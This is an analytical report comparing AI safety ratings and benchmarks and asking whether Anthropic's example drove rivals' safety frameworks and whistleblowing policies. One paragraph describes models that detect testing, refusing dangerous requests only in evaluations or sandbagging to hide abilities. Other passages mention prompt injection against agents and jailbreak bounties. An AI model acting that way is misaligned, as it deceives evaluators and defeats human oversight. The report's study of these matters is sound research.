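Agreement between two ratings is good evidence if the raters reached their views separately, but the Future of Life Institute and its peers did not. The institute based its indicators for safety frameworks on SaferAI's and used evidence that SaferAI supplied for the July 2026 edition. In the existential safety domain, it used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' technical safety research, adding later papers and missing companies. Four of its indicators for current harms are results from outside benchmarks, two of them run by the Stanford centre that publishes the transparency index.

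In one edition the borrowing may have gone further. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a July 2025 grading sheet, showed reviewers percentage scores on criteria that match SaferAI's. For risk governance, Anthropic had 48%, OpenAI 38%, xAI 23%, Google DeepMind 16% and Meta 15%. For naming someone responsible for every key risk, xAI had 75% and Google DeepMind 0%. These are probably SaferAI's own scores, because they are close to the ones it later published, and they very likely influenced the reviewers who read them. By November 2025 the institute's sheet on the same subject set out what each framework says about matters such as audits, and in 2026 the institute said it left all scoring to its reviewers.

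The shared material is only a limited part of the index, though. Safety frameworks are one of six domains, and the research list informs one of four indicators in another. Removing the frameworks domain from the July 2026 grades leaves the five companies that SaferAI also rates in the same order, so the borrowed criteria can't account for all the agreement.

A broader dependence remains even if no rater borrows from another, because all of them read what the companies publish. Suppose a company's score is the sum of its true practice $T_i$, an error $C_i$ that every rater makes because the company describes itself unusually well or badly, and an error $e_{i,r}$ that belongs to rater $r$ alone. If these are unrelated, two ratings correlate at

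$$\frac{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_C^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

If the three variances are equal, two ratings correlate at 0.67, but each correlates with true practice at only 0.58. Even if all companies had the same practices ($\sigma_T = 0$), the ratings would still correlate at 0.5, because both would reflect how well each company writes its documents.

### Scope, measurement and weights

Financial firms have rated companies on environmental, social and governance matters for much longer, and their disagreements are well studied. MIT Sloan reports an average correlation of 0.61 between the ratings of five prominent agencies. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019), in *Aggregate Confusion*, matched the agencies' categories with one another and divided the disagreement into three parts:

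- Scope, where agencies include different categories, accounted for 38%.
- Measurement, where agencies assess the same category differently, accounted for 56%.
- Weights, where agencies give a category different importance, accounted for 6%.

They also found a rater effect, meaning that an agency's overall opinion of a firm influenced the scores it gave the firm in specific categories. Berg and colleagues later extended the data to six agencies.

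The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind mostly because they rate different things. In July 2026 the Institute's letter grades put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta by 1.0 points in risk assessment, 1.3 in current harms, 0.3 in safety frameworks, 1.0 in existential safety, 0.4 in governance and 1.4 in information sharing. Of these domains, SaferAI rates only safety frameworks, which contributed 0.3 of the 5.4 points, or 6%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's approach as depth over breadth. On frameworks alone, the Institute had Google DeepMind slightly ahead, while SaferAI had Meta ahead by one percentage point.

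Weights can still change the order of companies with close scores. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta on risk treatment, 27% to 20%, but lower on the other three. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would move just ahead of Meta.

Raters also clearly disagree over measurement. For example, METR and the Future of Life Institute interpret Google DeepMind's policy on halting development differently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they require tests, and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. A rater has to translate these differences into one scale, so two careful raters may reach different scores.

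Measurement would probably explain more of the disagreement if the Future of Life Institute gathered its own evidence on frameworks. It is unclear whether the institute's panel also has a rater effect. Anthropic leads in five of the institute's six domains, which could mean that the company is generally better or that reviewers who think well of it give it higher grades in every domain. The reviewers' individual grades would help distinguish between these explanations, but the institute keeps them confidential.

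### What the model tests measure

A safety benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of requests, so it measures behaviour more directly than a policy rating does, though it covers only the behaviour that those requests test.

Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests, which cover resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), social bias, simple dangerous requests, hostile conversations, and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, measures how often a model refuses 5,694 requests that break regulations or company policies. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, fairness and privacy as well as safety. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard has six harder tests, including attacks on models acting as agents, hazardous virology questions, and pressure to lie.

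Artificial Analysis' Safety Index, from December 2026, combines five evaluations and gives refusals of harmful requests more weight than answers to harmless ones. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy because the right response often depends on judgment or context. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without added safety filters, as a determined attacker could. This realistically compares what attackers can get, but it doesn't isolate how well each developer trained its model.

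The next table compares developers' benchmark results with their policy grades. The policy column averages the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 letter grades for five domains. It leaves out the current harms domain because that domain includes these benchmarks. The institute collected the results in May 2026 and had none for Meta's model.

| Developer | Policy grades (out of 4.3) | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
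|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.52 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.94 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |
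| Rank correlation with policy grades | | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

All four correlations are positive, so the policy grades carry some information about behaviour. Much of the correlation comes from the two ends of the table, where Anthropic and OpenAI do well on nearly everything and Mistral does badly. The relationship does not hold in the middle. Google DeepMind's policy grades are 1.4 points better than xAI's, but the two tie on three benchmarks and xAI is ahead on the fourth. On the hazardous virology questions, where a lower score means safer behaviour, xAI scored 43.9, close to Anthropic's 42.3 and far better than OpenAI's 84.0 or Google DeepMind's 99.5. Alibaba Cloud had the best HELM Safety result but had not published a safety framework.

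AIR-Bench has the weakest correlation, possibly because it contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a model that refuses too much loses no points. Z.ai came first on it, with 0.94, but scored 0.46 on the HELM test that also checks for unnecessary refusals.

In the test that best matches the policy grades, attackers try to make an AI agent misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in material it reads. OpenAI scored 41.5 and Anthropic 44.5, against 68.0 for Google DeepMind, 75.8 for Z.ai and about 90 for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral (lower is again better). The rank correlation with policy grades among these seven is 0.92. Any developer can train a model to refuse an obvious request, so it would make sense for companies with serious safety programmes to stand out most under attack. But with ten or more separate tests, one was likely to match the grades well by chance.

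### Safety scores of models from 2024 to 2026

HELM Safety is the best available benchmark for testing convergence because it has results for models released over several years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts these results by release year. The 16 models from 2024 average 0.87 with a spread of 0.09, and the 21 models from 2025 average 0.93 with a spread of 0.04. The average rose and the spread halved, which is upward convergence.

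It disappears when only the same developers are compared. The 2024 group included several small or older-style open models with low scores, such as DBRX at 0.63, whose developer has no model in the 2025 group. The table below shows each developer's best-scoring model from 2024 and from 2025, along with the flagship models that the Future of Life Institute checked in May 2026.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | May 2026 |
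|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Google | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Alibaba | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mistral | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 0.90 | 0.91 | |
| Average without Meta | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Spread without Meta | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Scores barely changed between 2024 and 2025. The leaders had little room to improve, and the others gained at most 0.02. Stanford HAI thinks leading models are approaching a ceiling above which the benchmark can't distinguish them. A ceiling favours convergence, because a developer at 0.98 can gain only 0.02 while one at 0.85 can gain 0.15. Mistral still failed to close the gap, which is some evidence against convergence.

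The wider spread in 2026 is less reliable than it looks. Google's model scored 0.00 on the social bias test, and its average evidently excludes that score. Mistral's model scored 0.14, which is lower than random guessing would get on three-option questions. The test accepts only exact matches, so both models may have answered in the wrong format. Without that test, the 2026 spread is 0.07. The benchmark therefore shows no upward convergence among these developers, but it isn't strong evidence of divergence either.

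Other series are less suitable for tracking developers over time. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, compares models under normal use and under attack. Most models were rated "good" or "very good" under normal use, and nearly all did worse under attack, some by a full grade or more. The published attack results identify models only by number, so readers cannot follow a developer from one release to the next. The Artificial Analysis index has just begun.

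In China, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested what models would enable people to do, and could not rule out that most of the models had entered its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks. Such tests measure danger, which tends to grow with ability, so a careful developer could look worse than a careless one if its model is stronger. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that monitors the risks of frontier models, would be another natural source for a series. However, it now has a tie to Z.ai, one of the companies it would need to compare, because three people from Z.ai contributed to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

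### What each kind of evidence misses

Policy ratings depend on what companies disclose, even about outside testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a non-disclosure agreement covers the results of tests before release, and that it has the final say on what goes into its published report on a model. Google DeepMind also decides what its reports say about such tests. Both companies pay outside testers but say that payment never depends on the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of companies' practices because outsiders have no reliable way to judge safety claims.

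Benchmarks avoid that dependence but cover a small part of what can go wrong. xAI's model scored 0.98 on the HELM test of simple dangerous requests, which includes requests related to abuse. But HELM Safety tests only text, so it would not have caught the reported use of Grok to make sexual images of minors. Many of its questions are public, so developers can train on them, deliberately or not. In four of the five tests, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 judge the answers, and their developers, OpenAI and Meta, also have models in the comparison.

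A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. It might refuse a dangerous request in a test but comply in ordinary use, or hide an ability that would trigger stronger safeguards, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI and Meta have had an outside research group, Apollo Research, look for such behaviour. It checked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for sandbagging and Meta's Muse Spark for awareness of being evaluated. If newer models are better at recognising tests, their benchmark scores could rise from one year to the next even if they treat real users the same way.

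## Whether leading developers caused the changes

Some safety practices spread between 2023 and 2026, but several possible causes occurred at about the same time. The best evidence that a leader's example mattered is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar policies within eight months of Anthropic publishing its own in September 2023, although no law or joint promise required them to. Most later changes came near a deadline, after a scandal, or when several companies' models reached the same dangerous ability.

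### The world without the example

Suppose that company $i$ scores $Y_i(1)$ in the actual world, and would have scored $Y_i(0)$ in a world where Anthropic never published a safety framework but everything else was the same. The effect of Anthropic's example on that company is

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$$

Nobody can observe the second score, so any causal claim about the ratings depends on a guess about it.

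The simplest guess is that the other companies would have stayed as they were without Anthropic's influence. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the average score of the fixed six excluding Anthropic rose from 1.08 in December 2024 to 1.43 in July 2026. Crediting Anthropic with the whole rise of 0.35 points assumes that neither new laws, the redesign of the index, nor anything else affected the other five scores in those 19 months. If the five would have reached 1.43 anyway, Anthropic had no effect. If competition would have pushed them down to 0.90 without Anthropic, its effect was 0.53 points, more than the whole rise.

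The lack of upward convergence doesn't refute the race to the top, because scores might have been worse without it. The institute's scores also have no baseline from before Anthropic's policy. The first edition came out 15 months after the policy, so the 2024 scores of OpenAI and Google DeepMind already include any early influence it had on them.

### The case for norm-setting

The order of events fits Anthropic's account. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic published its own. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised in Seoul to write such frameworks.

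Some of the policies also use similar wording. METR quotes Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help for people with "basic technical backgrounds". OpenAI's concerns help for anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and Microsoft's gives a science or engineering education as its example. The most common dangers across the twelve policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Meta called its first policy the Frontier AI Framework and now has an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, a name that sounds more like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

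A leading developer can also influence others through the law. California's SB 53 required companies to do what Anthropic had already been doing for two years. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that legislation now draws on developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic also publicly supported the bill, according to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. If lawmakers turned a leader's practice into a legal duty, the leader influenced every company that later complied. A study that subtracted the effect of the law would then underestimate the leader's influence.

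In its revised policy, Anthropic says it hopes to advance its recommendations for the industry through "example-setting", technical research, industry groups and policy advocacy. Only the first is norm-setting in the strict sense. The ratings would show the same rise whether one method worked or all four did.

### The case against

The frameworks had a common source in METR, which introduced the idea in 2023 before Anthropic became the first company to try it. The Leverhulme Centre's review found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already preparing their own frameworks in October 2023, only weeks after Anthropic published its framework. They may have started in response to Anthropic, but they may equally have been working on the same idea more slowly.

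Former colleagues may also write similar policies even if neither employer is following the other's example. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and so had Beth Barnes, who founded METR. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent systems, joined Anthropic in May 2024. None of the ratings tracks such moves, so their influence is hard to estimate.

Companies also copied the form of a framework more readily than its demanding parts. On SaferAI's scale, Anthropic and OpenAI could each gain about nine or ten points by adopting what the other already has. Google DeepMind and OpenAI weakened their pause commitments before Anthropic did. If Anthropic had set a strong norm, they should have kept those commitments at least as long as Anthropic kept its own.

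The case against Anthropic's influence is weaker for the first two companies to follow it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, than for the others. METR's proposal and shared staff may explain why these two were receptive to the idea, but a rival's published policy probably still made it easier for their safety teams to get one approved. Anthropic's example is much less plausible as the main reason Amazon or Cohere published a framework more than a year later.

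### Rival causes and their dates

| Date | Possible cause | Change at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | METR introduces the idea of frameworks | Anthropic publishes the first one in September |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | OpenAI publishes its framework in December |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Google DeepMind publishes its framework |
| February 2025 | Deadline for the Seoul promise | Twelve companies have a framework by March |
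| July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | xAI and Google DeepMind revise their frameworks in August and September |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, in force from January 2026 | Anthropic publishes a whistleblowing policy in December, and OpenAI revises its own in January |
| First half of 2026 | EU enforcement (August 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) approach, and Illinois prepares a similar law | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta revise their frameworks |
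| September 2026 | White House accord with AI companies | None that a rating could have recorded yet |

Possible causes arose every few months, so almost any change will closely follow one of them. The February 2025 deadline still stands out because so many companies published frameworks at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, more than half in that year. Companies that were only following Anthropic had no particular reason to wait until early 2025.

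The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, came too late to have affected any published score, but it will make the next editions of the ratings harder to interpret.

New capabilities are another cause, which a timeline of laws and summits would leave out. The Future of Life Institute recorded in its evidence for the July 2026 index that three companies had found their latest models dangerous enough in biology or chemistry to need special protection. Anthropic required at least its existing protections for Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High" risk, and Meta found that Muse Spark would be high-risk without safeguards. Companies whose models become dangerous at about the same time may adopt the same safeguards without copying one another.

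Rewards for jailbreaks illustrate the problem. In May 2025 Anthropic opened a continuing programme that paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer a range of dangerous biological questions. The top reward that month was $25,000. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its ChatGPT agent, also for biological questions, and it repeated the offer for GPT-5.5 in 2026.

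The timing and the amount make imitation look likely, but each company also had a new safeguard to test. Anthropic's programme tested protections that it had just introduced for a model with possibly dangerous biological abilities, and ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI treated as High risk in biology. The EU's code, published the same July, also gives bug bounties as an example of how to monitor a released model.

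Companies can also agree on a practice. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. If their practices become more alike afterwards, coordination will be a more natural explanation than companies following one company's example.

### The reflection problem

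The economist Charles Manski described a general version of this difficulty in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Members of a group may behave alike because they respond to one another's behaviour, respond to what the other members are like, or share the same circumstances. Manski compared this to watching a person and their reflection move together. An observer who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell which one caused the other to move.

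OpenAI, for example, might have written a framework because Anthropic had one, or because it feared losing staff to a company with Anthropic's reputation for caution. Or both companies might have been responding to the same government. Under all three explanations, OpenAI and Anthropic would end up with similar frameworks.

A simple model shows why averages can't separate imitation from a shared cause. Suppose company $i$'s score is

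$$y_i = a_i + b\,\bar{y} + s$$

where $a_i$ is the company's own inclination, $\bar{y}$ is the industry average, $b$ is the strength of imitation and $s$ is a shared cause, such as a law. Averaging over all companies and solving for $\bar{y}$ gives

$$\bar{y}=\frac{\bar{a}+s}{1-b}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta\bar{y}=\frac{\Delta s}{1-b}$$

The average of the fixed six rose by 0.38 points between the first and last editions. That rise could come from a shared cause that added 0.38 points with no imitation ($b=0$), or from one that added 0.19 points, which imitation then doubled ($b=0.5$).

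The fact that one company moved first is only weak evidence that it influenced the others. Suppose METR's idea reached three companies on the same day, and they took three, six and eleven months to turn it into a policy. It would look as if the second company had followed the first and the third had followed both, even if none had read another's work. A better test is a case where the leader acted for a reason its rivals didn't share. OpenAI's publication of its whistleblowing policy after a scandal, discussed below, comes close.

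### Being rated can change conduct

A rating may itself cause the improvement it records. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel studied how several hundred companies responded to environmental ratings. Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than others, especially if they were in highly regulated industries or had inexpensive ways to improve. The rating agency had expanded its coverage, which allowed the study to compare newly rated companies with others. The study measured performance by toxic emissions, so a company couldn't improve its result just by learning what the raters wanted to read.

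An effect like this would look like catch-up, with the worst-rated companies gaining most. The Future of Life Institute's scores show little sign of it. From July 2025 to July 2026 the catch-up slope was almost zero, and xAI's score fell. DeepSeek, which entered the index in last place, still had no safety framework a year later. Poor ratings may matter less to AI companies whose customers and investors care mainly about how capable the models are.

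Companies can also change their behaviour to suit the measure. Espeland and Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) describes how some American law schools responded to magazine rankings by moving applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes, whose students the ranking didn't count. The average score of the counted students rose, although the schools taught the same people. IBM's answers to Stanford's transparency index, which closely followed the sample answers supplied, may be a milder case.

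Answering the institute's survey is the clearest example of conduct that exists only because of a rating. Among the fixed six companies, the number that answered rose from two to five. Cumming called the participation of five companies a win for transparency, and it was, since the answers included information that companies hadn't published. But the companies were responding to a rater's request, so the increase can't show that safety norms were spreading by themselves.

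### Criteria taken from the leaders

In a young industry, raters often base their standards of good practice on what the leading companies do. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged four companies to publish whistleblowing policies "to match OpenAI's transparency standard". It also told xAI to improve its draft framework to match the efforts of Anthropic and OpenAI. This is sensible advice, but using these companies as the standard makes the ratings less useful for testing the leaders' influence.

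Suppose a leader has safety practices A, B and C, and its rival has B and D. A rater that checks for A, B and C gives the leader 3 out of 3 and the rival 1. If the rival replaces D with A, its score rises to 2, although it still has only two practices. The leader already has the top score, so the average rises and the spread falls, and the scores show upward convergence. But the rival has only become more like the leader, and if D was a better safeguard than A, the rival is now less safe.

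METR's list of common elements has some of this bias. METR first identified the elements in August 2024 by comparing the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it is unsurprising that all three later had every element on the list. The list still describes well what the policies contain, but it can't show that those three companies had chosen the right practices.

Criteria from other industries, such as SaferAI's, avoid this problem. Even Anthropic, the best-rated company, scores badly on SaferAI's criteria. The Future of Life Institute rates the quality of whistleblowing policies using 29 sub-indicators, mostly from international guidelines and an EU directive. Anthropic scores 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Google is slightly ahead of OpenAI here, but would be behind it in a rating based on publication, because Google hasn't published its policy.

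The law can affect a score in the same way as a leading developer's practice. In 2026 the institute gave its reviewers summaries of relevant duties under the EU code and the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. It told them not to use the summaries as a grading rubric, but reviewers who had just read what California's SB 53 requires may well have given companies more credit for doing it. Better compliance would then raise a company's score both by changing its documents and by matching the reviewers' idea of good practice.

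### A test with practices that no law required

If leading developers set norms, practices should spread even when no law requires them. If companies mainly respond to the law, required practices should spread much faster than voluntary ones. Comparing the July 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index provides a small test of this.

| Practice | Legal position | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
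| Published safety framework | California has required one from large developers since January 2026 | 5 of 7 companies | 5 of 9 |
| Human uplift trial of the graded model | The EU code gives such trials as an example of a method | 1 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Published whistleblowing policy | California requires protection and an internal channel | 1 of 7 | 2 of 9 |

#### Safety frameworks

The same five companies had a framework at both dates, so no new company published one as American and European legal deadlines approached. But the Future of Life Institute observed that companies published fuller versions of their existing frameworks during that period, and the average framework grade for the fixed group of six companies rose over the year.

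Before the Seoul summit, no company had a legal duty or a joint promise to write a framework, and the known adopters were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All the other frameworks on METR's list had appeared by March 2025, before the EU had finished its code and before California had passed its law. Companies may have prepared for rules they expected, since the EU had already adopted its AI Act, but the public promise made at Seoul, which set a deadline, fits these dates better than either law does. Anthropic's example may have been enough for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, its close rivals, while a wider group published only after making a promise that outsiders could check.

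#### Human uplift trials

Anthropic was the only company with such trials in July 2025, and the count had already fallen to zero by December. California's law requires companies to summarise their risk assessments but, as the institute quotes it, doesn't require a particular method.

The fall to zero exaggerates what happened, because the institute grades only one model per company. Anthropic had run two trials for Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of the model the institute graded. In one, experts with doctorates tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. If the institute had graded Opus 4.6, the count would have been one of nine.

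Google DeepMind's models had also been part of a trial in which Panoplia Laboratories compared how well novices did real laboratory work when they could use language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with how well other novices did with only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, coordinated the trial and paid part of the cost. Google DeepMind used preliminary results in its risk assessment. Joint funding may spread a costly practice more effectively than hoping each rival will copy it alone.

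Anthropic wasn't the first company to run such a trial either, since OpenAI published one with 100 participants in January 2024. The practice began at more than one company and never became routine at any of them. Uplift trials are expensive, and they raise ethical problems because researchers have to find out whether people can do something dangerous without letting them do it. These problems make it hard for the trials to become a norm, so their failure to spread is weak evidence about cheaper practices.

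#### Whistleblowing policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a scandal largely about its own conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a researcher who risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In July 2024, further reports said that its agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before going to regulators, which OpenAI denied.

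This comes close to the kind of event needed to address the reflection problem, because OpenAI had a reason to publish that its rivals mostly lacked. If its example had strongly influenced other companies, they should have followed soon, but no other company in the index did so for 14 months.

Anthropic was the next to publish, in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says that Anthropic was the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that supports people in the industry who report risks. Its description is generous, because Anthropic had several other reasons to act:

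- In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute had advised it to publish.
- AIWI had started a public campaign in the same month. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's open call, cites the institute's index in support.
- California's governor had signed SB 53 in September. The law took effect two weeks after AIWI's report of the publication, and it requires an internal channel for anonymous reports.

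The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), a grading sheet from November, records that Anthropic had already told the institute it planned to share more. The rating, the campaign, the law and OpenAI's example therefore all came before the decision became public. AIWI also supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies, so the rating and the campaign weren't independent pressures.

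According to the institute's summary, the Californian and Illinois laws protect employees from retaliation and require a reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported. SB 53 didn't require companies to publish their reporting procedures, but a company that has to write one anyway can publish it with little extra work. A federal law was still only a proposal in August 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

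Meta's wording points more clearly to the law. Meta told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, a phrase that also appears in SB 53. The procedure will also cover breaches of Meta's own framework, as Anthropic's published policy does for its framework, so both the law and Anthropic may have influenced it.

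There is some evidence of rivalry after Anthropic published its whistleblower policy. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reported that OpenAI updated its own policy after Anthropic took similar steps, and that the update could put pressure on other companies. By July 2026, no third company in the index had published a policy.

Publishing a policy may also do little for employees. Anthropic's document covers only breaches of its scaling policy and leaves other misconduct to unpublished rules. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to her objection, but outsiders can't easily check this. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that later dismissals at OpenAI show the danger of self-policing. Koch founded AIWI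 and campaigns on this subject, but OpenAI's policy had been public for about two years by then, so publication alone evidently hasn't ended disputes over dismissals.

#### How much the test can show

Anthropic, the supposed leader, was the only company in a year to newly adopt either of the two practices that no law required. This is evidence against a strong, general race to the top, but three practices and nine companies are too few to rule out a weak one. The practices differ in both cost and legal status, so the test can't show whether uplift trials failed to spread because no law required them or because they are expensive. A company may also adopt a practice privately, in which case a rating would not reflect it.

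### Studies that could do better

Keeping indicators constant would remove the effect of redesigns, which account for much of the apparent change. The Future of Life Institute and Stanford could each keep a core set of items for several years and score new items separately. The core items should come from sources outside the leading companies, so that a leader can lose points and a rival can gain them by doing something different.

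Dated adoption records would show who moved first. For each company and practice, a rater would record when the company began the practice, when it published it, and what reason it gave. The Future of Life Institute's index can't show this reliably because its editions are six months apart. Its December 2025 sheet on bug bounties lists only an OpenAI programme that excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI had offered its biology reward that July. A reader of the index alone would think OpenAI followed Anthropic about a year later than it did.

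The records should include the text of the companies' frameworks. If a company's framework and Anthropic's policy share phrases that don't appear in METR's original proposal, the company is more likely to have imitated Anthropic. Early drafts and interviews with their writers would be even better evidence, since they could show whether a policy team cited a rival when it asked for approval.

Having a single panel re-grade the old evidence would separate changes in the companies from changes in the graders. The panel should see the files on the fixed set of six companies in random order, with names and dates removed, though reviewers would still recognise some companies. Four editions make 24 files in each domain, so a reviewer who covers all six domains would give 144 grades. Including a few files twice would also measure how consistent each reviewer is, which the published grades can't show.

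**Comparison across jurisdictions** could help to isolate the effect of a law. If $\Delta_C$ is the average change among companies that a law covers and $\Delta_N$ the change among companies that it doesn't, the estimated effect is

$$\delta=\Delta_C-\Delta_N$$

Comparing the change in grades at companies covered by a law with the change at companies outside it removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally. A rough trial can use the institute's grades for safety frameworks just before and after SB 53 came into force, treating the five American companies as covered and the three Chinese ones as not covered.

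| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 1.90 | 1.94 | +0.04 |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | 0.23 | 0.47 | +0.23 |

The estimate is −0.19, which would mean that the law lowered grades, but it is far too imprecise to support that conclusion. Under the earlier assumptions about disagreement between reviewers, the difference would have to be about 0.64 points to exceed the noise. Companies also had three months' notice of the law, and four of the five American ones weakened or had already weakened their pause commitments for other reasons. A better study would track many specific provisions, some required by the law and some not, instead of one grade for the whole framework.

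The White House accord of September 2026 has made outside audits a weaker test of whether rivals follow Anthropic. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to have a third party check each year whether it follows its policy, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Before the accord, a rival that hired an auditor well ahead of 2028 might have been following Anthropic. But according to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to put the accord into practice by hiring outside auditors before the end of 2026. Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are not part of that agreement, so if any of them hires an auditor before a law requires it, imitation will be a more plausible explanation than it is for the six.
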